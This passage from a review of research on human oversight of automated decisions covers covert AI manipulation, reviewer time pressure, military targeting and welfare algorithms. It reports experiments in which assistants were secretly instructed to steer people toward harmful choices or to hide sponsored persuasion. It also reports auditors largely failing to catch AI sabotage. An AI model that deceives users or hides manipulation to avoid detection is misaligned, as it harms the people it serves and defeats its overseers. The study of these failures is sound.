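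*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did include an honest assistant. Its 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had four options, one best and three harmful in some way. In the purchases, one harmful option cost more than the stated budget and another had a low price but a subscription that would exceed the budget over time. Participants rated the options, talked with an assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again. One version of the assistant was meant to help. Another had a secret instruction to steer the person towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instruction plus a list of psychological tactics.

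When making purchases, people who talked with the steering assistant switched to a harmful option in about 61% of cases, compared with 28% or 36% for the honest assistant (the paper's abstract and results give different figures). The hidden aim added about 26 to 33 percentage points. For emotional problems, harmful switches rose from 12.8% with the honest assistant to 42.3% with the steering assistant.

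Few participants voiced any suspicion. Without being asked, 13.2% of those who discussed purchases with the steering assistant raised the possibility that it had a hidden motive, as did 28.9% of those whose assistant also had the list of tactics. The tactics seem to have made the steering more noticeable, but they made no clear difference to how many people switched to a harmful option, though the groups were small. About 87% of people in the steering group without the list still called the assistant helpful.

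Some of the harmful options were nearly gross mismatches, since anyone could compare the price with the budget. Participants saw the options before the conversation and could still choose a bad one afterward. Apparently, a persuasive account of a decision can make reviewers less reliable at checks they are able to do.

A larger experiment shows more clearly what a manipulator loses by concealing the manipulation. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and the rest talked with an AI assistant. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of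 the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no steering.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first but neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |
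| Persuading assistant, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Open persuasion raised that by about 41 percentage points, and hidden persuasion by about 21. Hiding the intent roughly halved both the effect and the chance of detection. A manipulator who needs only a few decisions, like the official with the fuel, might well accept a smaller effect for a lower chance of being detected.

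Most people did not notice any steering. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuading assistant reported bias, and only 14.6% did when the persuasion was hidden. Those who noticed could usually identify books that were being promoted. The books they named were sponsored 80% of the time under open persuasion and 68% under hidden persuasion. If the same holds for allocation, a reviewer who suspects that someone is favouring the depot may find the affected deliveries fairly quickly, but nothing prompts the reviewer to suspect it.

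Even the group with labels and a warning scored only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suspect that some participants didn't count an openly labelled promotion as bias, so the figure may understate how much they noticed. Still, the warning didn't protect them much, since more than half chose a sponsored book.

### Changed explanations

An explanation can be false even when the recommendation it accompanies is unchanged. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) describes an early experiment on this. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was politically biased, and whether a text was toxic. An AI system gave them its answer and an explanation that showed how much each fact or word had contributed.

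The researchers first collected decisions from 272 people to learn how explanations influence people's decisions. They then altered the explanations to push a new group of 310 people towards unfair decisions, such as judging that men earned more than $50,000 and women did not. The altered explanations still had to support the system's original answer, so people saw no open conflict between the two. About 600 others saw explanations from two standard methods.

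People who saw altered explanations made less fair decisions about income and reoffending, with a larger gap in false positives between groups. For political bias, the gap in false negatives grew instead. For toxicity, the effect was weaker and could be due to chance. All groups of participants rated their explanations similarly for transparency, usefulness and trust.

Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything abnormal in manipulated explanations, but the participants' ratings don't quite establish that. Nobody asked the participants whether someone had tampered with the explanations, and each person saw only one kind, so they couldn't compare a genuine explanation with an altered one. The experiment does show that satisfaction with an explanation is no sign that it is genuine. An agency that surveyed its reviewers about how clear they found the program's explanations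 would not learn whether anyone had altered them.

*The Illusion of Choice* (Choi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, is a more recent study that tested manipulation directly. It used a system that retrieves documents and draws on them to advise on a decision. In the manipulated version, the researchers planted misleading sources and instructed the system to slant its presentation of the evidence. The false input and the false explanation therefore supported each other, as the raised damage scores and the note about blocked roads do. The researchers used artificial decisions so that each had a known right answer.

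Manipulation lowered people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points, and that of AI agents deciding on people's behalf by up to 28 points. Even after disclosure, only 60% of the people who had used the manipulated system recognised the manipulation, and the false-positive rate was 30%. This gives a d′ of about 0.8, less than half that of the drone operators, who had a camera to check against. When new evidence arrived, 40% of people corrected their first decision, compared with 93% of the AI agents. However, the agents had a higher false-positive rate for honest systems, at 48%.

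The 50-point drop is the largest that *The Illusion of Choice* reports. It also comes from a setting where the manipulators controlled nearly everything participants saw. A relief reviewer who can phone a district has an independent source of information that these participants lacked.

### From choosing for oneself to reviewing for others

Most of these people were making choices rather than reviewing them. Salvi and colleagues' participants picked a book for themselves, which can't be wrong in the way that delivering fuel to a thief is. Sabour and colleagues' participants imagined themselves as customers and talked with the assistant at length, which gave it many chances to persuade them. The relief reviewer reads only a list and a few notes, has a duty to look for faults, and can compare one delivery with hundreds of others. These differences should make manipulation easier to detect.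 But the book buyers knew their own tastes, while the reviewer has never seen the villages and may have a minute for each line.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) did test people as supervisors. Participants dealt with web pages designed to trick them, either alone or while supervising an AI agent that did the clicking. In 14 of 16 tasks, they fell for fewer tricks when supervising, but they also paid less attention to anything outside the agent's path. Two participants inspected only the browser tab the agent had opened and missed the manipulated alternatives in the others. Similarly, a reviewer who follows an allocation program's list line by line may never look at the other districts that could have had the truck.

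Reviewers may also do better when they expect manipulation. Warnings roughly doubled the detection score among the book buyers. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), live disclosure of an assistant's manipulative tactics cut the average shift in people's beliefs from 15.3 to 3.3 points on a 100-point scale. But reviewers who expect manipulation can still miss it. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors looking for deliberate sabotage scored 0.59 on a measure of how well they distinguished sabotaged from honest research, where 0.5 is chance.

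No published experiment appears to have planted both gross mismatches and targeted manipulations in the same allocation task, so nobody knows how much harder the manipulations are to catch. Comparing the drone operators' 78% with the 8.6% for people using compromised assistants doesn't settle this, because the two groups differed in almost every other way. The operators knew which drone to check and had an accurate camera feed, while the people using the assistants had a job to finish and little reason to suspect anything.

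A warned reviewer would also raise many false alarms. With the same hit rate (60%) and false alarm rate (30%) as the participants in *The Illusion of Choice*, the reviewer would flag about seven of the official's twelve fuel deliveries and miss the other five, while also flagging about 296 of the 988 honest ones.

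## What happens to review as decisions come faster?

A faster program may give the relief reviewer less time to look at each delivery, give them more deliveries to review in a day, or send the trucks sooner after announcing a delivery. These changes affect review differently, though people tend to call them all "speed". A reviewer with fifty deliveries and 20 seconds for each can read every line but can't phone a district. With 1,000 deliveries and a minute for each, the reviewer can read carefully at first, but will be tired by the end or still reading when the trucks are due to leave. A reviewer with a single delivery and a 30-second veto window has no time to find out whether the bridge is open, even with nothing else to review.

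If the program announces a delivery every 20 seconds and a proper check takes 60, one reviewer can properly check at most a third of the deliveries. The share of errors that the reviewer catches is:

share of errors caught = share of cases reviewed × hit rate on reviewed cases

A reviewer who does the full check on a third of the deliveries and skips the rest catches 20% of all errors if the hit rate is 60%. Spending 20 seconds on every delivery catches more, as long as the hit rate stays above 20%. Whether it is better to skip cases or to rush therefore depends on how much the hit rate falls as reviewers spend less time on each delivery.

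At level 5 of the ten-point scale, a delivery waits until the reviewer approves it, but at level 6 it leaves once the time for a veto runs out, so it also matters whether deliveries are announced in bursts. If the program announces five at once, and the reviewer has two minutes to veto them and needs one minute to check each, three trucks leave unchecked, even if the reviewer has nothing to do for the rest of the hour.

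### New schedules every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) tested how the pace of proposals affects people who supervise an automated scheduler. Each operator oversaw several unmanned vehicles in a simulated military mission. The vehicles searched for hidden targets, tracked the ones they found and destroyed hostile ones. Software assigned the tasks and planned the routes, so the operators supervised both allocation and planning, much as the relief reviewer does. They also had to identify targets in images, answer messages from a command centre and approve every weapon launch.

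The scheduler could produce a new plan within seconds, but the experimenters limited how often it prompted operators. Every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, a button turned green and a sound played if the scheduler had a plan that it rated better than the current one. An operator who pressed the button could compare the two plans and accept the new one, reject it or try to change it. Operators could also request a new plan at any time. If an operator did nothing, the vehicles carried on with the last plan the operator had approved, apart from swapping tasks among themselves.

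Faster prompting kept the operators busier and made the mission less successful. But Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) report in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* that at least a third of operators ignored the set intervals, and that operators generally couldn't wait the full 120 seconds before replanning. Those who ignored the scheduler's requests and replanned rapidly on their own initiative increased their own workload and made the vehicles perform worse.

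In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Clare (2010) reports that operators who worked with the scheduler's prompts, called "Consenters", performed significantly better with a lower workload. People who had played video games tended to cooperate more with the software, while those with negative attitudes toward unmanned aircraft tended to do worse. About 35% of participants found the planner frustrating, and one complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do".

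Consenting here meant agreeing to look at a new plan, which the operator could still reject, so the result doesn't show that reviewers should do as the software asks. The operators also sorted themselves into the groups, so the Consenters may have been better operators overall. The experiment shows that a fast stream of proposals can harm the work that review is meant to protect. But it measured how well the vehicles did and didn't plant bad plans to see who would approve them, so it gives no hit rate at any of the three speeds.

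### Letting operators set the pace

One possible remedy is to let people choose how often the software interrupts them. Clare, Maere and Cummings tested this with 29 operators, who each flew three 15-minute missions. The missions started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and operators could change the interval to anything from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off.

| Starting interval | Median interval over the mission | Result |
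|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | Fewest targets found, least time tracking them |
| 45 seconds | 45 seconds | Most hostile targets destroyed |
| 120 seconds | 93 seconds | Targets found and tracked about as well as at 45 seconds |

Operators used the dial in 62% of the missions, but mostly stayed near their starting interval. With the dial, they were busy for a similar share of the time whichever interval they started with, whereas fixed short intervals had made operators busier in the earlier experiment.

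Performance still suffered when the mission began with prompts every 30 seconds, and the reason is unclear. On average, operators looked at new plans about equally often in all three conditions, so the number of reviews can't be the reason. Clare and colleagues point to a framing effect, in which the starting pace shapes how people work. Nearly everyone who started with prompts every 30 seconds replanned rapidly, while those who started with prompts every 120 seconds varied more in their habits. The sound of the prompts may also have interrupted people who then decided not to look, though the experiment didn't test this.

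The operators did not seem to notice the difference, rating their confidence at about 3 out of 5 in every condition. The programmers in the coding experiment also felt confident about defects they had missed. An agency that relies on its reviewers to report when the pace is too fast might therefore get no warning.

The best pace also depends on the goal. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), an earlier account of the follow-up, found that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking. For the relief agency, more frequent revisions might get trucks around newly blocked roads sooner but leave staff less time to check their loads.

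Using the same simulator, Cummings, How and colleagues found in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that human guidance still improved performance by up to 50%. The gain came from work such as directing vehicles towards areas the software would have neglected. People made no significant difference on tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. If that holds for relief work, a reviewer under time pressure would do better to check whether the plan neglects a district than to recalculate the routes.

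Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, built a computer model of how overload might develop. In the model, an operator who sees the mission going badly intervenes more often, which helps as long as there is time to think. Once the operator is busy more than 70% of the time, each extra intervention starts to help less. In one simulation, the operator kept getting busier beyond about 80% while contributing less and less to the mission. This vicious circle is plausible, but the simulation can't confirm that it happens, because Clare built the loss of effectiveness into the model. The model closely matched how much of the area the vehicles searched, but it explained at most 4% of the variation over time in how often operators replanned.

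### What a countdown does to a single judgment

Two experiments isolated the effect of time pressure by giving people the same kind of case with and without a countdown. The effects were small in both experiments, neither of which involved allocation.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 302 online workers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People do little better than chance at this. Each participant gave an answer, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. The advice was wrong for half of the 24 reviews. For eight of the reviews, participants earned their 50-cent bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

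The time limit reduced accuracy slightly. Participants took about 20 seconds per review with the limit and 30 without it, so they hurried more than they needed to. The effect was clearest among participants who also saw a ChatGPT-generated explanation of the advice. Under the time limit, they were less likely to fix their own mistakes when the advice was correct and more likely to give up a correct answer when it was wrong. They seem to have become worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice (a loss of sensitivity, in signal detection terms), rather than generally more or less trusting of the AI. The group without explanations showed no comparable drop.

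*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 expert pathology staff, most of whom had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown and blurred after 7.5 seconds, though participants could still answer after the time ran out.

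Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on the AI by how far the second estimate had moved from the first:

reliance = distance moved from own first estimate / (distance moved + distance still left to the AI's estimate)

Reliance is 0 if the expert kept the first estimate and 1 if the expert adopted the AI's. Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. Suppose a pathologist first estimated 40% and the AI estimated 60%. The pathologist's second estimate would be 49.8% at a reliance of 0.49 and 51% at 0.55. The increase in reliance is statistically significant (p = 0.005), but a change of about one percentage point would seldom alter a diagnosis.

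Some of that small change may not be reliance. The formula counts any movement away from the first estimate, even if someone just guesses differently when they see the same image two weeks later. Ten-second guesses are probably less consistent, which could raise the score of a person who ignored the AI. More reliance also doesn't necessarily mean more error, since the AI's estimates were very accurate for about half of the images and poor for many of the others. Rosbach and colleagues compared reliance between the two conditions, not accuracy.

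Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, meaning that experts would accept wrong advice more readily when it matched their own earlier mistake. Instead, the link between making a mistake and accepting advice that matched it was slightly weaker under the countdown. They suggest that hurried experts may follow the AI whether or not it agrees with their own judgment. The experts' confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

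These modest effects are reassuring for quick judgments of a single text or image, but they are a poor guide to checks that take a fixed amount of time. Suppose that comparing a village's damage score with a recent photograph takes four minutes. Cutting the review time per delivery from five minutes to three would reduce the hit rate for falsified damage scores almost to zero, because reviewers could no longer finish the comparison. It would hardly affect the hit rate for obvious errors, such as vaccines on an open truck. An agency that measured only obvious errors would wrongly conclude that its reviewers coped well with the faster pace.

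### Fewer audits or worse audits

Reviewers with too many cases may examine each one badly or skip some. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch* (Arslan, 2026) distinguishes between these two failures in a simulated disaster where patients competed for hospital beds. Every participant was an AI agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small language model. Four agents assessed patients, three allocated beds and two audited the allocations.

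The simulated patients came in pairs with identical medical needs, differing only in an attribute such as nationality, religion or phone brand. Arslan counted an outcome as biased if the two patients were treated differently. Errors in the simulation can therefore be identified, which is rarely possible when real scarce resources are allocated. The arrangement with separate auditors produced 70 biased outcomes among 1,152 pairs.

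The auditors could review as many cases as they liked in half of the runs, and only one per time step in the other half.

| | Unlimited audits | One audit per step |
|---|---|---|
| Biased outcomes reviewed | 100% | 65.6% |
| Reviewed biased outcomes caught | 81.6% | 85.7% |
| All biased outcomes caught | 81.6% | 56.2% |

The loss came entirely from cases that nobody looked at. Arslan had expected pressure to make the audits worse, as research on human accountants suggests, but found no sign that it did.

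These percentages are based on only 38 biased outcomes with unlimited audits and 32 with the limit. Of those 32, the auditors reviewed 21 and caught 18. With so few cases, the true catch rate for reviewed outcomes under the limit could plausibly be anywhere between about 65% and 95%, so a considerable decline in review quality might have gone unnoticed.

The design also made a decline in review quality unlikely, because the limit reduced the number of audits without shortening any of them, and a language model doesn't get tired or worry about the queue. A relief reviewer with 200 deliveries still to read can speed up, and people working through long lists generally review fewer cases and spend less time on each. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about human judgment under a heavy workload. It does show that a reviewer whose quality stays constant can still miss almost half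 of the errors when audits are limited, and that a high catch rate on the reviewed cases can hide this.

When Arslan reran the overloaded cases with the riskiest decisions first in the queue, the auditors reviewed 91.7% of the biased outcomes instead of 65.6%. The share they caught rose from 56.2% to 79.2%, though that gain could be due to chance (p = 0.092). A decision counted as risky if it denied a patient treatment or if its stated reason mentioned a protected attribute. This ordering helps only when biased decisions have features like these, and the official who diverts fuel would make sure that the twelve deliveries had none of the features that move a case up the queue.

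### Ten attack plans in eight seconds

A series of US Air Force trials shows how far planning can outpace review. In the 2025 trial, the task was to plan attacks on specified targets using only the aircraft and weapons available. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, 2025). The AI tools were therefore about 400 times faster per plan.

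Claude said some of the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Breaking Defense (2026) later described the mistakes that planning algorithms had made in recent Air Force tests as subtle, which suggests that a reviewer couldn't find them by glancing at one line.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* adds that the software was about as accurate as people. That is compatible with Claude's remark if many of the human plans wouldn't have worked either. The article also reports that, in one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. So at least a fifth of that program's recommendations seem to have failed for the same reason. A reviewer who understood the fault could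 have fixed them all at once. Otherwise, the reviewer would probably have approved the same mistake repeatedly.

Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, a person would need more than 100 hours to read one company's output. A commander needs only one good plan for each problem, so in practice the software would have to cut the roughly 300 options per problem down to a few. That puts the reviewer at level 3 on the ten-point scale, choosing from a shortlist without seeing what the program left out.

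The next trial's results were more favourable to the machines. The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best machine solutions were 97% viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable. The Air Force team observed no hallucinations (made-up facts) in the software's output. An Air Force colonel told Breaking Defense that machine errors in a separate trial of AI planning aids were "on par with human error".

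These figures support a serious argument that better planners need less human correction. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of bad plans and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If people write 100 plans and 52 are bad, the reviewer approves about ten bad plans and 43 good ones, so 19% of the approved plans are bad. If the best machine writes 100 plans, only three are bad before review. The same reviewer would stop two or three of those but also reject about ten good plans. When delays cause deaths, reviewing the machine's plans may do more harm than good.

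The comparison favours the machines, however, because it sets the best machine solutions against typical human performance. A commander who buys an average system, or who uses a good one on a problem unlike those in the trial, shouldn't expect a 97% success rate. Total failures could also rise if faster planning lets a force carry out more operations. At a 52% failure rate, 100 operations produce 52 failures, while twenty times as many operations at a 3% rate produce 60. The reviewer will probably also catch a smaller share of the errors, since people flag less when errors are rare and check less when a program is usually right.

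Trained staff wrote a workable plan only 48% of the time, so they may also be poor at recognising one. But checking a plan for broken constraints is easier than writing it, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean they would miss faulty plans. The trial would have had to plant faulty plans to measure how often reviewers caught them.

A viable plan can also be wrong. It can have enough fuel, suitable weapons and correct timing but send the aircraft to a building that is no longer a military site. The Air Force figures measure whether the plans would work, assuming the targets were what the planners believed they were.

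### Ten seconds to stop a Patriot missile

Reviewers have the least time to veto a decision in air defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22 to 23 March it hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, and on 2 April it hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

Mary Cummings, who later co-wrote the replanning experiments, has said the Patriot's operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. But the official British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. By this account the crew launched the Patriot missile themselves, which is closer to approving an action at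 level 5 than to failing to veto one at level 6. The ten-second figure may describe a different mode of operation, so it doesn't establish how long either crew had.

More time would probably have saved the Tornado, since the inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the battery crew also had limited information. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery did not have its own communications equipment, which limited its view of the wider air traffic. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had had more time but the same information, the aircraft might still have been labelled wrongly on their screen.

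Waiting was also dangerous, because a crew that hesitated might have died if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile. In the formula for the best threshold, the harm from a needless veto was therefore very large, so even a well-informed operator would have needed strong evidence to hold fire.

In 2005 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and recommended more human oversight and control. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, which gave Patriot units many chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. With that many classifications, even a tiny error rate can cause deaths. Rare errors among so many classifications also make the reviewer's task harder, because nearly every hour without an alarm gives the reviewer more reason to believe the system is right.

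### Twenty seconds for a target in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system named Lavender. The officers said that it marked people in Gaza as suspected militants and that the army treated its output almost as if a person had made the decision. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day.

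The reported content of the check matters more than its length. The officers said they mainly confirmed that the target was a man, because the armed groups' military wings have no women. This catches only one kind of obvious error. According to the same report, the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the people Lavender marked had little or no connection to a militant group. Some merely shared a name with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. A man marked for such a reason would pass the check even if the officer spent five minutes on it.

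The Israeli military rejected this description. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

The two accounts conflict over what the system does, and outsiders can't settle that. They conflict less over the time spent on review, because a rule can require an independent examination without setting its length. The interviews don't show that 20 seconds was typical, since the figure comes from an officer's recollection of one phase of the war. The workload alone doesn't explain the figure. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes, so an officer with no other duties could have spent much longer on each. If the account is accurate, other duties,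 orders or habit must have kept the checks so short.

In the large experiment, Israeli military personnel were reluctant to approve an AI system's targets. That makes it less likely that unthinking approval is the general rule, but it can't show what a particular officer did when he had 20 seconds and was told to check one fact.

### A thousand targets in a day

In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff select targets. Reports put the number of targets in the first day at more than 1,000, or one every 86 seconds. That rate alone doesn't show that review was inadequate, because the time available for each target also depends on the number of reviewers. If each person works for 12 hours and reviews different targets, 10 reviewers would have an average of about 7 minutes for each of 1,000 targets,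 and 100 reviewers would have about 72 minutes.

| Number of reviewers | Time per target |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7 minutes |
| 50 | 36 minutes |
| 200 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

Armed forces also prepare many targets before a war begins, so much of the review could have taken place weeks or months earlier. But a large staff doesn't guarantee a thorough review. If every target has to pass the same lawyer or commander, that person has 86 seconds for each, however many analysts work on the earlier steps. An outsider can't judge the review from the number of targets per day, and would need to know how many people could stop a strike, how long each of them spent on it, what sources they saw and how often they said no.

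Preparing targets in advance carries its own risk, because a building's use can change before the strike. During the war, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, and officials blamed outdated data. It is unclear whether AI played any part in selecting the school. Outdated data can mislead a human analyst as easily as a program, so the officials' explanation is not evidence for or against Maven's involvement.

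If the officials are right, the error resembles the relief program's use of an old census, because both began with outdated information and every later step could have been correct. A reviewer with two hours and the same outdated record could have approved the strike as readily as one with 86 seconds. A recent photograph of the site might have exposed the error within seconds, if someone had time to request it and the authority to delay the strike until it arrived.

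## Does human review correct errors in public services?

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of many civilian AI systems, but it excludes military ones. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design high-risk systems, including programs for deciding who receives public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

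None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date need to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that installs a program in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting Article 14.

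Article 14 also sets no standard for how many errors an overseer should catch. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on suppliers and doesn't adequately address how design and working context cause automation bias. Awareness alone is probably a weak safeguard. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their cockpit aid could give faulty advice, and they still followed most of its wrong directives.

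### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court cases from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven, including the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, call for human involvement that is "meaningful" or more than superficial.

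All of these policies assume that a person can notice and correct an algorithm's errors. Green argues that most research contradicts this. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges departed from risk scores, they often did so to detain people whose scores favored release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green adds that if people can't correct an algorithm's errors, an oversight rule leaves its faults in place, makes it look safe to adopt, and lets the supplier and the agency blame a junior official.

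Some of the documents do cite human discretion as a reason to accept an algorithm. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing, reasoning that judges could decide how much weight to give them. The Pennsylvania county with the child-welfare hotline defended its program by pointing to its workers' willingness to use their own judgment. But these cases don't show that the courts or the county would have rejected the scores without human review, so Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to establish than the claim about people's performance.

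The hotline also doesn't fit Green's argument well, because screeners there compensated for many wrong scores. Green acknowledges this and doesn't propose removing people from decisions. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify its algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain approval after public review before using it. Few agencies have such evidence, but an experiment involving a Colorado county provides some.

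### A risk score for child-protection teams

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studied how child-protection workers in one county decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county can't visit every family and investigates about 30% of reports. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers went through the new reports, looked up each family's history and discussed what to do until they all agreed.

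The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Grimon and Mills randomly assigned families to two groups, and the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child in only one of them. The score estimated how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years, from less than 0.5% for a score of 1 to 48% for a score of 20. It summarised past records, nearly all of which the workers could also look up, and did not take the new allegation into account. The program did not recommend a decision, and nobody had to consult it, but the teams' notes show that they looked at the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

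Grimon and Mills measured harm by counting six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as visits for injuries or exposure to drugs. Access to the score reduced an index combining all six by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital visits involving an injury fell by 21%, from 0.17 to about 0.13 per child, although that result on its own is not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.068). The share of children with extremely high levels of harm fell by 60%, but Grimon and Mills had not planned that comparison in advance.

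The teams achieved this without investigating more families, apparently by making better choices about which ones to investigate. Among the children they investigated, the share in whom the investigator found an injury rose from 6% without the score to about 11% with it. The children they decided not to investigate also suffered less harm later when the team had the score, though this difference was of borderline statistical significance. Investigations can't explain it, since these children weren't investigated after their first report.

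Workers did not achieve this result by following the score. The share of children they investigated was almost the same at every score, whether or not the team could see it. There were good reasons to depart from the score. A child with a clear allegation of sexual abuse and no history would get a low score, yet state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history would get a high score even if the new report described nothing that counts as abuse. Many children with high scores had also been investigated recently, so another investigation might have added little.

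Workers were better at choosing when to depart from the score once they could see it. Among children with a score of 20 whom the team decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average without the program, but only 0.1 above it with the program (p = 0.07). When workers had the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills suggest that a ready summary of the family's past left workers freer to consider what had changed. The benefits came almost entirely from complex cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

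The effects on inequality are less certain. In the group without the score, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. The estimated gaps were 50–80% smaller with the score, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Teams without the score also investigated Black children with below-average risk far more often than other children at similar risk, and this difference largely disappeared when teams could see the score. But only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

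Grimon and Mills conclude that workers given the program's scores probably did better than the program would have done alone. This comparison rests on a simulation, because the law didn't allow a trial group in which the program decided. The simulation's assumptions favoured the program, and its results for child harm were statistically indistinguishable from those of workers given the scores. The case for keeping workers in the decision is stronger on fairness. Investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores would have meant investigating Hispanic and low-income children considerably more often, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

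This is good evidence against the view that officials who depart from an algorithm usually make things worse. It is weaker evidence that they catch an algorithm's errors, because the trial included no planted false scores and so could not measure how often the teams would catch them. The teams also had unusually good conditions, with a fresh allegation that was not in the program's data, several colleagues to argue with, and training on what the score left out. The relief reviewer has none of these advantages and works alone from the program's own data, with a minute for each delivery.

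### Overrides as a limited budget

Officials who are free to override a rule may still follow it when they disagree, because each override uses up something limited, such as a place in a housing programme or a supervisor's patience. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model this limit in *Budgeting Discretion* as a fixed number of overrides that a caseworker can use over a given period.

In the model, two households compete for one place at each step. The standing rule gives it to the household in greater need, but the other household might benefit more. The caseworker sees how much an override would gain and either uses one or saves it. The best policy is to override only when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later:

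threshold = V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

Here τ is the number of decisions left, including the current one; k is the number of overrides left; and V is the total benefit the caseworker can expect from the remaining decisions.

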